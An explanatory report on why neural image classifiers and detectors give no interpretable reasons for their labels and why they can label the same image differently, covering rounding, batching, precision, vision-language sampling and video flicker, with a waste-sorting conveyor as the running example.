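# Why image classifiers give no interpretable reasons, and why they can answer differently on the same image

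## How an image classifier turns pixels into a label

An image classifier is a computer model that assigns an image one label from a fixed set, such as "can", "bottle" or "carton". An object detector draws boxes around the objects in an image and gives each box a label and a score. Most of today's classifiers and detectors are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic. An automatic training process, rather than a programmer, sets the constants in that arithmetic, called weights. These systems puzzle their users because they output labels without explanations and can output different labels for what a person would call the same picture.

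In this example, which uses invented scores, a fixed camera hangs above a conveyor belt and a detector reports "can" whenever its score for that label passes 0.50. On one frame showing a drinks can, the score is 0.57 and the detector reports the can. On the next frame, which looks no different to the operator, the score is 0.48 and the detector reports nothing. The set-up is realistic. *SortWaste* (Inácio, Proença and Neves, 2026) uses footage of a waste-sorting line in Portugal, filmed from about 100 cm above the belt at 1920 by 1080 pixels and 60 frames a second. One of its eight classes, "metal", covers beverage cans and food tins.

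### From the camera to a grid of numbers

A digital image is a grid of numbers. In a greyscale image, each number is a brightness from 0 (black) to 255 (white), and a colour image has three such grids, for red, green and blue (Birchfield, 2026, *Introduction to Computer Vision*). One frame from the belt camera therefore contains 6,220,800 numbers. The can appears only as a patch where values near 220 are next to values near 60.

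Cameras usually compress their frames, so software first decodes the compressed data to rebuild the pixel grid. It then resizes the frame. The company Ultralytics publishes a default target size of 640 pixels a side for its detector YOLO26, so software shrinks the frame to 640 by 360 and pads the edges to reach a shape the network accepts. A can that was 150 pixels long is now 50 pixels long. Each new pixel is an estimate from several old ones, and programs differ in how they calculate it. *SysNoise* (2023), a benchmark of mismatches between training and deployment software, lists decoding, resizing and colour conversion as three steps that can slightly change the pixel values even when the file is the same.

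### Layers, logits and scores

The grid then enters the network. Arthur Frost describes the basic operation of a convolutional layer in the script of a video explaining image networks. A small grid of weights, called a filter, slides across the image. At each position, the layer multiplies every weight by the number beneath it, adds up the products, adds a constant (the bias) and replaces any negative result with zero.

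Suppose a three-by-three filter has +1 along the top row, 0 in the middle and −1 along the bottom, with a bias of −100. Where a bright part of the can (220) lies above dark belt (60), the weighted sum is 3 × 220 − 3 × 60 = 480, and adding the bias gives an output of 380. On bare belt, the top and bottom rows cancel, leaving only the bias of −100, which is replaced with 0. The filter therefore detects edges where a bright area lies above a dark one. Without replacing negatives with zero, or some other nonlinearity, any stack of weighted sums would be equivalent to a single weighted sum, so extra layers would add nothing.

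A real layer runs many filters, and each later layer runs its own filters over the previous layer's outputs. According to Ultralytics, the smallest YOLO26 detector has 2.4 million parameters (weights and biases) and does 5.5 billion arithmetic operations on a 640-by-640-pixel image. The largest has 55.7 million parameters and does 194.4 billion operations.

The last layer produces one raw number per label, the logit, written z. A classifier that must choose one label out of K usually converts its logits into probabilities with the softmax function:

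p_i = e^(z_i) / (e^(z_1) + … + e^(z_K))

Suppose the logits are 2.0 for "can", 1.5 for "bottle" and −1.0 for "carton". Softmax turns these into 0.60, 0.37 and 0.03, and the answer is "can". The gap between the two highest logits, here 0.5, is the margin. If the margin shrinks to zero, "can" and "bottle" tie, and any further shift toward "bottle" changes the answer. The inputs where the margin is zero form the decision boundary.

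Detectors such as YOLO26 instead put each logit separately through the sigmoid function:

σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The scores need not add up to 1, so a crushed can may pass 0.50 as both "can" and "foil tray", or as neither. A logit of 0 gives a score of 0.50. For a detector, the margin is the gap between the score and the threshold it must pass. The two belt frames have logits of 0.28 and −0.08, which put their scores 0.07 above the threshold and 0.02 below it.

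The score of 0.57 means a 57% chance that the object is a can only if the detector is calibrated. *Do We Still Need Non-Maximum Suppression?* (2023) defines calibration as the score always equalling the probability that the detection is correct. The sigmoid maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, but it does not guarantee calibration.

Unlike networks that slide filters over the image, a vision transformer cuts it into patches, turns each patch into a list of numbers, and repeatedly updates every list with a weighted sum of the others. It computes those weights from the image itself, so a single layer can carry information from one end of the can to the other. Transformer detectors in the family that began with DETR output a set of objects directly (Jocher, Qiu and colleagues, *Ultralytics YOLO26*, 2026). A vision-language model takes images and text and answers in text, choosing each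 word or piece of a word from a softmax over a large vocabulary. It can therefore write a sentence that begins with "because", but the same sort of arithmetic produces that sentence, and whether it describes what produced the word "can" needs a separate check.

### The threshold and the overlapping boxes

The operator chooses the threshold, which is not part of the network. Ultralytics sets it to 0.25 by default and describes settings of 0.5 and above as giving fewer, more certain predictions. At 0.25, both belt frames would have produced a report. Some of the apparent inconsistency in the network's output therefore comes from the choice of threshold.

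One can also sets off many detections. For an input of 640 by 640 pixels, YOLO26's dense output has 8,400 candidate boxes, and neighbouring candidates cover nearly the same pixels. Two strongly overlapping windows on one object both score high because their content is almost identical, as *Learning non-maximum suppression* (2017) explains. The usual remedy is non-maximum suppression. The software ranks the boxes for a label by score and keeps the highest. It then deletes every other box whose overlap with that one is too large, and repeats with whatever remains. The measure of overlap is the area two boxes share divided by the area they cover together, and a common limit is 0.5. If three boxes around the can score 0.57, 0.55 and 0.52, only the first survives. (YOLO26 also has an alternative output of at most 300 boxes, which training has shaped to give one box per object, so it can skip the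 merging.)

A can may drop out at any of these stages. Miller, Moghadam and colleagues (2022), in *What's in the Black Box?*, list the ways for detectors that start from a grid of candidate regions:

- no candidate covers the object;
- the step that refines the box pushes it off the object;
- another label passes the threshold and the right one does not;
- no label passes, so the object counts as background;
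- a badly placed box with a higher score deletes a well-placed one.

The operator at the belt cannot tell most of these apart, because the usual symptom is a missing box.

For each can it reports, the detector outputs six numbers: four for the corners of the box, one for the score and one for the class. The output has no field for a reason. The Ultralytics software can also save a heatmap with the prediction. This is a form of saliency map, a picture that scores each pixel by its importance to the output, under some definition of importance. The heatmap is an optional extra computation, and the detector doesn't use it to reach its answer.

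### What training requires

Training sets the weights automatically, using examples that people have annotated. In the Portuguese dataset, each annotation consists of a box marking where the metal is and a class name. Annotators spent about six minutes on each frame but did not record how they recognised the metal.

The network processes a training image, and a formula called the loss turns the mismatch between its output and the annotation into one number. For a sigmoid score p on an object that really is a can, a common choice is −ln p, which gives a loss of 0.56 for a score of 0.57 and 0.05 for a score of 0.95. Calculus then shows which direction to move each weight to reduce the loss. The slope of the loss with respect to the logit is p − 1, or −0.43 for the can at 0.57. The training program moves millions of weights slightly in these directions, takes the next batch of images, and repeats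 the process for many passes through the data.

This procedure may produce a rule such as "cylinder with a rim and a pull tab" if that lowers the loss, but it does not require one. If most cans in the training images lie on a wet patch of belt, weights that respond to wet rubber also lower the loss. Wet rubber would then be a spurious feature, one that predicts the label in the training data but is not part of the object. The loss contains no term that distinguishes it from a pull tab.

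### Why full access to the arithmetic gives no reason

If a network's weights are public, an engineer can print every weight and every intermediate sum. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) calls it a paradox that researchers know the network's formal parts exactly and can compute its output for any input, yet still do not understand the system. A person doing one operation a second would need about 174 years to repeat the smallest YOLO26's work on a single full-size input. They would end up with the number 0.28, and none of the steps, though all correct, would explain why the object is a can.

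*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) distinguishes between understanding a whole model, its individual components and its training algorithm. The belt detector's training algorithm is short enough to study. A single multiplication is easy to follow, but its contribution to the label "can" is not. The whole model is far too complex for anyone to understand at once.

Søgaard (2024), in *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks*, attributes the opacity of neural networks to their size. He calls a network "inference-opaque" when experts cannot tell by inspecting it why, in general, it gives a certain output for a certain input. He argues that a small decision tree is easy to read but one with a million nested conditions is not, even though each condition is still plain. Other writers blame the hidden units, which have no assigned meaning. Søgaard replies that science routinely uses compound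 quantities, such as mass (volume times density), and that these confuse nobody as long as they are simple. He is probably right that size alone is enough to make a network unreadable. His answer on hidden units is weaker, because they lack the name and use that mass has. The dispute makes little difference for the can, because the detector has both problems.

### What would count as a reason

People accept very different things as answers to "why did it report a can?", so the term "interpretable reason" needs a definition. In this report, an interpretable reason must meet three conditions.

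A reason passes the recognition test if it names features a person can recognise, such as a rim. A printout of 2.4 million parameters fails, however accurate it is. The test follows *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017), which defines interpretability as the ability to explain or present "in understandable terms to a human".

The dependence test is whether the output depends on those features. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) separate faithful explanations, which reflect how the model reached its output, from plausible ones, which convince people. "It has a pull tab" is a plausible explanation for any can, but it is not faithful if the score stays at 0.57 after someone paints the tab out of the image. Jacovi and Goldberg add that people cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful just by looking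 at it, since anyone who already understood the model would not need an explanation.

A reason passes the prediction test if it lets a person forecast what the model will do when the features change. Doshi-Velez and Kim propose a test like this, in which people see an input, an output and an explanation and must say what change would produce a different output. *Would this change your answer?* (2026), which concerns language models, applies the same standard, that a reader should be able to learn from a faithful explanation what would change the behaviour. If the proposed reason is "a bright ellipse on a dark background", a person would predict that a loose jar lid will also be labelled "can", and that a can standing on white paper may not be. Either forecast could turn out wrong, so the reason can be falsified. In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues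 (2026) require claims about a model's workings to be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive.

Lee and colleagues also show why the dependence test alone is too weak. They imagine training data in which every doctor is male and every man is a doctor. A unit inside the model that responds to doctors then looks the same as one that responds to men, until somebody tests the model on a female doctor or a man who isn't a doctor. Rims and pull tabs appear together on the belt in much the same way.

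A short description of billions of operations may never pass all three tests perfectly. Jacovi and Goldberg agree, calling strictly faithful interpretation a "unicorn", and want degrees of faithfulness instead. It seems sensible to judge all three tests by degree. A reason that lets us predict the detector's answer on nine out of ten altered frames is useful, provided someone has measured that rate.

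### Three meanings of "the same image"

The complaint that a detector gave two answers for the same image can describe three different situations, and each has its own causes.

In one case, the same model receives an image twice with identical pixel values. In theory the answers must match, because a neural network is a deterministic function, which always gives the same output for the same input. Any difference has to come from how the arithmetic is carried out, for instance from rounding error when the hardware adds the same numbers in a different order. A user can also cause a difference without noticing, since the Ultralytics settings let them change the processor, batch size or numerical precision while the weights stay fixed.

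More often the frames only look alike. At 60 frames a second, a belt moving at half a metre a second carries the can about 8 millimetres between frames. Sensor noise, compression and small changes in the light alter the pixels even when the belt stands still. The network then receives two different inputs, so it should give two different scores. With a margin of 0.07, a small difference can be enough to make it miss the can. The inputs also differ when two programs decode the same saved file differently, although the user sees a single file name.

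Two trained versions of a model, such as last year's and the one the supplier installed in spring, can also give different labels to a bit-for-bit identical frame. Training usually starts from random weights and takes the images in a random order, and Søgaard stresses that the result can be very sensitive to that order. Two versions can therefore end up with different weights even when the training images and code are the same, and the same can may fall on opposite sides of their decision boundaries. Freezing the weights would end this kind of disagreement, but it would not stop a model from recognizing a can in one frame and missing it in the next.

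## Running one model repeatedly on identical pixels

Suppose the operator saves the frame that scored 0.57, freezes the detector's weights and runs the same pixels through it a hundred times. Rounding in the arithmetic can make the logits differ, though usually only slightly. Bigger differences tend to have other causes, such as a training setting left on by mistake or, in a vision-language model, deliberate random sampling.

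### The order of addition

Neural networks mostly use floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed count of significant digits and round off the rest. Schlögl, Hofer and Böhme (2023), in *Causes and Effects of Unanticipated Numerical Deviations in Neural Network Inference Frameworks*, illustrate this with an imaginary computer that keeps only one significant digit. It can store every whole number up to 10, but only multiples of ten between 10 and 100.

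This computer's answer to 7 + 4 − 5 depends on which numbers it combines first. If it starts with 7 + 4, it gets 11, which it has to round to 10, and ends with 10 − 5 = 5. If it starts with 4 − 5, it gets −1, which needs no rounding, and ends with 7 − 1 = 6.

Real processors keep far more digits. The usual 32-bit format, single precision, holds about seven decimal digits, so each rounding error is very small. But a detector does billions of operations on one image, and every layer starts from the previous layer's slightly wrong numbers.

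### How the machine picks an order

Adding a long list of products one at a time would be slow, so processors add several at once. A chip with 256-bit instructions can handle eight single-precision numbers together. It keeps eight running totals and combines them at the end. A chip with 512-bit instructions can keep sixteen, which groups the same products differently. Splitting the work among processor cores also changes the grouping.

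Graphics processors (GPUs) add another source of variation because their software can compute a convolution, the sliding-filter operation, in several ways. It can follow the definition directly, rearrange the numbers into one big matrix multiplication, or first transform the image and filter, by Winograd's method or a Fourier transform, to reduce the number of multiplications. All these methods would give the same result with exact arithmetic, but with rounding, the transforms lose a little precision.

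No single method is fastest for every layer, so the software times them to choose one. In the set-up that Schlögl and colleagues examined, the framework TensorFlow fills a block of memory with random numbers just before the first image, times each available method once and keeps the fastest for that layer. If another program is using the same memory connection at that moment, a different method may be fastest. The operator could therefore restart the detector and get slightly different scores than before, even with the same weights, frame and computer.

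### One model on 75 platforms

Schlögl and colleagues ran trained image classifiers on 75 platforms, each a particular combination of processor design, core count and memory. Some were their own machines and the rest were in Google's and Amazon's clouds. They held the model, the input, the drivers and the TensorFlow version (2.5.0) fixed, and compared the final softmax probabilities bit by bit. The same model produced up to 26 different sets of probabilities for the same input.

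The 64 platforms without a GPU gave between 3 and 16 different results, depending on the model. Each platform gave the same result on every run, so all the variation was between machines. Using more cores reduced the variation. Nine Intel and AMD processor designs produced five different results with two cores each but only three with sixteen, apparently because each core's share of the work was then too small for the widest instructions.

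The 11 GPU platforms were less stable. They gave 8 to 10 different results depending on the model, and 39 of the 99 GPU outputs were not deterministic. To find out why, the researchers ran one classifier 33 times on a single Nvidia P100, starting a new session each time, and recorded which convolution method each layer used. They saw six different sequences of methods and four different outputs. Different sequences can give the same output because some methods do the same arithmetic and differ only in how they use memory. Once the researchers controlled for the influences they had identified, every output repeated exactly, which is good evidence that the timing race caused the variation, rather than unexplained randomness in the chip.

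Rounding errors can disappear in later layers instead of accumulating. If one run gives a sum of −3.00001 and another gives −3.00002, a layer that replaces negatives with zero makes them identical again. In the experiments, one convolutional layer also cancelled an earlier difference.

Label changes were rare, so nobody would have noticed any of this from the classifiers' accuracy. The experiment covered classifiers on one version of one framework. The exact counts would probably differ for a current detector, but the mechanism applies more generally.

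### When rounding can change the label

How much a rounding difference matters depends on the margin. Let ε be the most that any logit moves between two runs, and let g be the margin by which "can" leads "bottle" in the first run. In the worst case "can" falls by ε while "bottle" rises by ε, so

new margin ≥ g − 2ε

If g is greater than 2ε, the label is still "can", so the label can change only when an image's margin is at most 2ε. Kasa, Kasa and Negi prove this condition and a matching one for probabilities in *Same Text, Different Prediction* (2026). Their October 2026 experiments used text classifiers, but the proof doesn't depend on the type of input.

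With logits of 2.0 for "can" and 1.5 for "bottle", the margin is 0.5, so at least one logit has to move by 0.25 or more before the answer can change. Rounding in single precision moves logits far less than that. When Kasa and colleagues moved a text to a different position in the group of texts that a GPU was processing, its logits shifted by about 0.00001. A shift of that size could change the answer only if the margin were 0.00002 or less. In a hypothetical set of a million cans with margins spread evenly between 0 and 10, about two would be at risk. If the logits could move by 0.05, about 10,000 would be.

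The converse does not hold. A can with a tiny margin may keep its label through every run, because both logits may move up or down together.

When a detector compares a logit with a fixed threshold, rounding can change only the logit, so the limit is ε rather than 2ε. The missed can's logit was 0.08 below the threshold. For the detector to report the can, rounding would have had to raise the logit by that much, 8,000 times the shift in the text experiment. Unless the detector runs at low precision, the frames got different answers because their pixels differed.

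Non-maximum suppression, which deletes overlapping boxes, creates further near-ties. Two boxes may have almost equal scores for the same can, and a tiny change can then determine which one is kept. The label stays "can", but the box moves a few pixels. The 2ε limit applies here because both scores can change.

### Batch size and precision

Software often processes images in batches to use the hardware better. Batch size can change the order of additions, so an image's score may depend on how many others are in its batch. Many systems also save time and memory by storing numbers with fewer digits. For example, bf16, a common 16-bit format, keeps only two or three decimal digits.

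Kasa and colleagues measured both effects on text. They trained 180 classifiers, kept the 158 that clearly beat guessing, and changed one setting at a time while keeping the weights and text fixed. In single precision, changing the batch shape changed no labels in 226,104 comparisons and shifted probabilities by less than 0.00001. In bf16, the same kind of change shifted one prediction's probability by 56.7 percentage points. Labels changed mainly where the margin was small, as the 2ε condition requires.

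The type of classifier made a large difference. One type compares how likely the whole text would be under each label by adding up a score for every word or piece of a word, so errors can add up too. Switching a single example from single precision to bf16 changed about 1% of this type's labels, but none for the type that computes its label scores directly from the encoded input. An image classifier or detector looks more like the second type, which is mildly reassuring, but the percentages for text can't be assumed to apply to images.

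Eight-bit integers behave differently because they offer only 256 levels, so the software needs a scale that sets how much each level is worth. Some software calculates the scale from the largest value in the current batch. If that value is 400, each level may be worth about 3.1, but adding one very bright frame with a value of 800 raises this to about 6.3 for every frame. The can's score then depends on the content of the other frames in the batch. In the text experiments, swapping the other members of a 256-text batch changed about 3.7% of labels for the most sensitive type of classifier.

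A factory will probably face several of these changes at once, for example when the supplier moves a detector from a GPU to a cheaper computer that uses 8-bit integers. Kasa and colleagues found that, for text classifiers, such a move changed about 0.3% of labels for the most stable type and 5.6% for the most sensitive. For the worst single model, 39% of labels changed.

The largest effect in the study came from padding, not rounding. The inputs in a batch must be the same length, so the software pads short texts with blanks. In some models the padding shifted the position number attached to every real word, so the classifier received a different input. Across all the models, changing the padded length altered about 10% of labels. Something similar could happen to images if a program pads a frame differently depending on what else is in the batch, because the network would then receive a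 different grid from the same saved file.

### Training settings left on

If the outputs of two single-precision runs on the same frame differ by 0.1 or more, the cause is more likely to be a programming mistake than rounding. Three mistakes are common enough to check for first.

Dropout is a training technique that sets randomly chosen intermediate numbers to zero so that the network doesn't rely too much on any one of them. It should be off when the detector is in use. Suppose three numbers contribute 1.0, 0.7 and 0.3 to the logit for "can", for a total of 2.0. If dropout is left on at a rate of one half, the software doubles the numbers it doesn't set to zero, to keep the average the same. If it keeps only the 0.7, the logit for "can" is 1.4, and the detector answers "bottle", whose logit is 1.5. On the next run, dropout zeroes a different set of numbers, and the answer may change back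 to "can".

Batch normalisation rescales the numbers inside a network by subtracting an average and dividing by a measure of spread. During training, it calculates both from the current batch, but in use it should take them from values stored during training. If someone leaves it in training mode, the other frames in the batch affect the can's score. A filter output of 380 becomes 2.0 in a batch with an average of 200 and a spread of 90, but 1.0 if brighter frames raise the average to 290 and the spread stays the same. This mistake is easy to miss because repeating the same batch can give the same answer, but it can be found by running the can alone and then with other frames.

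During training, the code that loads images often crops or flips each one at random to add variety. If the same code runs when the classifier is in use, the network can receive different pixels from the same file each time. Comparing the pixels that enter the network on each run, rather than the saved file, shows whether the input changed.

In the framework PyTorch, one command, `eval()`, switches dropout off and makes batch normalisation use its stored values. It does nothing about random crops.

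### Sampling in vision-language models

Vision-language models can also vary because most of them generate each word by a weighted random draw. If a model gives "can" a probability of 0.60, "bottle" 0.37 and "carton" 0.03, and answers in one word, it will answer "bottle" in 37% of runs. Two identical requests will disagree about half the time, even with no arithmetic errors.

A setting called temperature controls the draw. The software divides the logits by the temperature before applying softmax, so a temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of "can" to 0.73. At temperature 0, the software takes the most probable word. *M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark of language models, reports that some reasoning models, which write a long chain of intermediate text before answering, do not accept that setting. Even at temperature 0, rounding can change which of two nearly tied words the software picks, and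 everything the model writes afterwards builds on that word. On a shared server the user can't prevent this, because the batch size depends on how many other customers are sending requests, as *DiFR* (2025) describes for language models.

*Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reports a test in which GPT-4o, by now an old model, classified 625 ImageNet photographs 31 times at temperature 0, choosing from 1,000 labels. Its accuracy averaged 74.69%, with a 95% confidence interval of ±0.19 percentage points. The paper doesn't count how many images switched between right and wrong, which can happen even when accuracy stays nearly constant. Three models with public weights (LLaVA-OneVision, InternVL3.5 and Qwen3-VL) repeated their results exactly, which shows that a vision-language model can be deterministic when its operator controls the whole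 set-up.

They also found that accuracy depends heavily on the other pictures in a request. When they sent GPT-4o ten images at a time, its accuracy on 6,250 images was 75.78% with the classes mixed at random and 86.03% when each request held a single class. The model tended to give every image in a request the same label. The other pictures are part of the model's input, so rounding doesn't cause this effect. The same picture of a can may well get a different label when sent with nine other cans than when sent with nine bottles.

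*CrossProjection* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) did count the individual changes, and it tested newer models: GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok-4.6 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. The models had to match a marked part of a building in one architectural drawing to the same part in another. Each model answered the same 96 questions twice at high reasoning effort. Depending on the model, 7 to 10 answers went from right to wrong and 6 to 12 from wrong to right. Terra scored 46 out of 96 in both rounds, even though 20 of its answers had changed between right and wrong.

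Li, Ruan and colleagues (2026) report an even higher rate in *A Deterministic Evidence Layer for Vision-Language Autism Screening from Naturalistic Home Video*. They used Gemini 3.1 Pro at temperature 0 to label 43 home videos as showing signs of autism or typical development. They ran each of eight combinations of pipeline and decision rule three times. Depending on the combination, 7 to 16 clips (16.3% to 37.2%) changed label across the three runs. They attribute this to the provider's servers. That may be right, but they also changed the random seed between runs, and they note that reasoning models sample their intermediate text. The experiment can't separate those causes. In a smaller test with Gemini 2.5 Pro, they kept the request identical across five runs, and the best and worst runs differed in accuracy by 7.0 percentage points, or three clips.

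Randomness does not explain most of the errors that Hong, Kim and colleagues (2026) report in *VLMs Trace Without Tracking*. They asked six models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, to list eight coloured dots in order along a spiral. Each model saw 300 images three times at its default settings. Agreement between runs on which images the model got right, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement), ranged from 0.64 for Kimi-K3 to 0.96 for GLM-4.6V. When two runs both failed on an image, they gave the same wrong sequence 42% to 74% of the time, although there are thousands of possible sequences.

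The drawings and home videos are much harder than a photograph of a can, and harder questions probably produce more near-ties between answers. The models in those two studies also write long reasoning before they answer, which gives an early difference more steps in which to grow. Testing the same model on easy and hard images, with and without reasoning, would show how much difficulty and reasoning each contribute. A change rate of 20% would be surprising for an ordinary can in good light, but not for a crushed can half under a carton.

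### Making runs repeat, and what it costs

The causes have changed little since the 75-platform experiment, but the remedies have improved. *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026), a study of image generators, notes that the frameworks' own documentation lists automatic algorithm selection and atomic operations as sources of variation. In atomic operations, parallel processes add to a shared total in whatever order they finish.

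Both TensorFlow and PyTorch have settings that request deterministic algorithms. TensorFlow's setting makes the software use the first available convolution method instead of timing the methods to find the fastest, which sacrifices some speed. *Impacts of floating-point non-associativity on reproducibility for HPC and deep learning applications* (2024) reports slower deterministic inference on an Nvidia H100, though for a network that processes graphs rather than images. The settings cover only some operations, according to *EigenAI* (2026), and different generations of GPU round slightly differently, so exact repetition requires using one type of chip.

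Fixing the batch shape removes another cause. The belt detector could always process one frame at a time, but this would leave part of the GPU idle. Newer matrix-multiplication routines avoid this problem by adding in the same order whatever the batch size. In the text study, Kasa and colleagues found that these routines made results identical to the last bit across batch sizes. The routines added almost no time for single inputs but took 1.3 to 1.5 times as long for large batches. For 8-bit integers, the equivalent fix is to set the scale once in advance, so that neighbouring frames cannot change it.

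Higher precision shrinks the errors without removing them. When Schlögl and colleagues ran one classifier on a set of processors, single precision gave nine different results and double precision, which uses 64 bits per number, gave four. Half precision gave only three because its coarser rounding hid many of the differences, but the machines that agreed seemed to do so haphazardly. Double precision takes twice the memory of single precision and is much slower on many GPUs, so moving from bf16 back to single precision is usually more useful.

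An operator can also limit the extra effort to inputs whose labels might change. Kasa and colleagues recomputed only the predictions with small margins, using a fixed reference set-up. This caught all 44 label changes in their held-out test while recomputing 22% of the inputs. At the belt, the detector could run quickly at low precision and repeat the calculation in single precision whenever a score falls between, say, 0.45 and 0.55. Consistent hardware also has a security benefit, since an attacker can exploit differences between machines.

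Customers of a hosted vision-language model can do little of this, because the provider chooses the chips, the batches and the routines. But they can use a fixed rule instead of the model to make the final decision. In the autism study, Li and colleagues had Gemini write a table of observed behaviours and then applied a fixed scoring formula to it. The number of clips labelled correctly in all three runs rose from 26 to 32 out of 43, partly because other changes to the pipeline improved its accuracy. The formula always gives the same result for the same table, but Gemini could still write a different table from the same video.

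## Video frames that look identical and get different labels

With fixed software and hardware, a detector can give the same output each time it runs on a saved frame, but a running camera almost never delivers the same frame twice. Suppose the belt has stopped with a can in view. On one frame the can's logit is 0.08, which the sigmoid turns into a score of 0.52, and the detector reports the can. On the next frame the logit is −0.04 and the score is 0.49, so the detector no longer reports it. The logit has changed by 0.12, far more than single-precision rounding could cause.

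This is flicker: a detection or label appears and disappears between neighbouring frames while the object stays visible.

### What changes while the scene stands still

Photons reach a camera sensor at irregular intervals. If a pixel collects 10,000 photons on average, the count typically varies by about 100, or 1%, so a bright spot on the can may read 220 in one frame and 218 in the next. The electronics add more noise, especially in dim light, when the camera amplifies a weak signal.

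Most video cameras also adjust their exposure time and amplification (gain) as they run, which brightens or darkens the whole picture. Fluorescent lights can have the same effect. They flicker about 120 times a second, too fast for most people to notice, so successive frames may catch different parts of the cycle.

Video compression then changes the pixel values again. It stores some frames whole and describes others by reference to neighbouring frames, so an unchanged patch of belt can have slightly different values from frame to frame.

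The can may also shift in the image by less than a pixel, for instance because a motor shakes the camera mount. A pixel on the can's edge that covers half can (220) and half belt (60) has a value of 140. If the can shifts by a quarter of a pixel, the value becomes 100 or 180. A shift too small to see therefore changes the edge pixels far more than sensor noise does, and many of a network's early filters respond to edges.

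### Removing the causes one at a time

In *Why is the video analytics accuracy fluctuating*, Paul, Rao and colleagues (2022) tried to separate these causes. They filmed a static scene of model cars and people under a fluorescent lamp and counted the objects that YOLOv5, an older relative of YOLO26, found in each frame. They measured flicker as the change in the number of correct detections between consecutive frames, divided by the true number of objects.

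The largest change was 17.4% with ordinary compressed video, 13.0% with frames fetched directly from the camera instead of decoded from a compressed stream, and 8.7% when the light was also flicker-free. These percentages match 4/23, 3/23 and 2/23, so the scene probably held 23 objects, and each step reduced the largest change by only one object in a single scene.

The camera's automatic settings remained. The researchers could not read each frame's exposure time, but they could cap it. The largest change was 13.0% with a cap of a quarter of a second and 8.7% with a cap of 1/120 of a second. A lower cap leaves the camera fewer exposure times to choose from, so this fits their view that automatic exposure causes much of the remaining flicker. The result isn't proof, because the cap can also alter the brightness and noise of every frame, and they did not measure sensor noise separately. Their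 significance tests compare average detection counts, so they show that each change affected the detector but not that it made the output steadier.

The size of the change also depended on the camera and the face detector. Under the same controlled conditions, the largest change was 13.1% with one camera and 4.4% with a camera from another manufacturer, and it ranged from 4.3% to 21.7% across three face detectors. A belt operator can act on this more easily than most users can, because the operator controls the lamps, the exposure and the compression.

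### How often labels flicker in ordinary video

Early evidence came from fixed public cameras. Tung, Kelleher and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Object Detection of Images from Network Cameras*, ran an early YOLO detector on 180 images that three cameras took one second apart. At a streetside café, the detector's count varied between zero, one and two people during 12 seconds in which one person stayed in view. Slower changes in light harmed detection more. The detector found a parked pickup truck with a confidence of 0.80 at 8 p.m. and 0.64 at 9 p.m., then missed it at 10 p.m., although the truck had not moved.

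Neighbouring video frames sometimes do differ, because an object turns or something passes in front of it. To exclude such cases, Shankar, Ramanan and colleagues, in *Do Image Classifiers Generalize Across Time?*, had four trained annotators compare one anchor frame from each video with up to ten frames on either side, about 0.3 seconds each way. The annotators discarded any neighbour with a noticeable change in motion, background or blur, or in which a distinctive part of the object had come into or out of view. This left 3,139 sets from two video collections, with a median of 20 similar neighbours each.

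The researchers tested 47 classifiers, first on the anchor frames and then on the worst frame in each set, so that one wrong answer made the whole set count as wrong. Median accuracy fell by 16 percentage points on one collection and 10 on the other. For three object detectors, the median fall in mean average precision, a standard accuracy score lowered by both misses and false alarms, was 14 points. Accuracy also fell by 11 to 12 points when the researchers scored only the boxes and ignored the labels, so the boxes varied between frames as well as the labels.

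Under the worst-frame rule, a classifier that misses the can in one frame out of 21 scores zero on that set, even though it is right 95% of the time. The 16 points therefore measure how many objects have their label change at least once in about half a second. That is useful for judging a system that acts on single frames, but it is little help in judging how long each error lasts.

The study also tested some obvious explanations. Removing the dissimilar frames had narrowed the gap for one classifier by less than two points, so visible changes did not cause most of it. Further training on video frames raised another classifier's accuracy on the first collection from 67.5% to 80.8% but left its drop at 15 points. Shankar and colleagues concluded that compression was not a major cause, which seems to conflict with the model-car result, but their check was weak. Leaving out one type of compressed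 frame cut the drop from 14.6 to 10.2 points, but it also cut the number of anchors from 1,109 to 415 and probably left fewer neighbours to search for a worst case.

The best model tested was CLIP, trained on 400 million pairs of images and text. It scored about 95% on the anchor frames of both collections, but 6 to 7 points lower on the worst frames.

A second way to measure flicker follows individual objects. Tung, Goel and colleagues (2022), in *Why Accuracy Is Not Enough*, took videos in which every person had an identity number and compared each pair of adjacent frames:

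consistency = (S − A − B) / S

S is the number of objects present in both frames, A is the number that the detector found only in the first, and B is the number that it found only in the second. If ten cans are in both frames and the detector finds one of them only in the first and another only in the second, consistency is 0.8, even though it found the same number of cans in each frame.

Four well-known detectors scored between 83.2% and 97.1%, depending on the detector and the video. Even at 97.1%, each object has a 2.9% chance of changing per frame, so at 30 frames a second it appears or disappears about once every 1.1 seconds. At 83.2%, this happens about five times a second. Some of the changes were reasonable, because the people in these videos walked about and could pass behind one another.

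### Flicker in current systems

These detectors and classifiers are old now, but newer ones flicker too. Taherin, Cano and colleagues (2026), in *ALBIREO*, ran YOLO26x, the largest detector in the family described earlier, on 200 dashcam clips with five annotated frames a second. Their software kept a list of confirmed objects, and the detector failed to find at least one of them again in 61% of the frames on which it ran. The figure was 56% for both YOLO11x and the transformer RF-DETR-Large.

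A street scene contains many objects, so the rate for any single car is much lower. Some of the unmatched cars may have been hidden or driven out of view. But the accuracy score rose from 0.577 to 0.617 when the software filled the gaps with predicted boxes, which shows that many were still there.

Tests on still images can leave out much of what makes video difficult. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Mishra, Tailor and Lone (2026) tested three traffic-sign recognition systems on a set of photographs and then on the videos from which other researchers had taken them. Mean average precision fell by 20 to 30 points, in one case from 94.5% to 65.7%. Flicker was only part of the reason, because whoever selected the photographs had excluded frames with severe glare or motion blur, and the video test included them.

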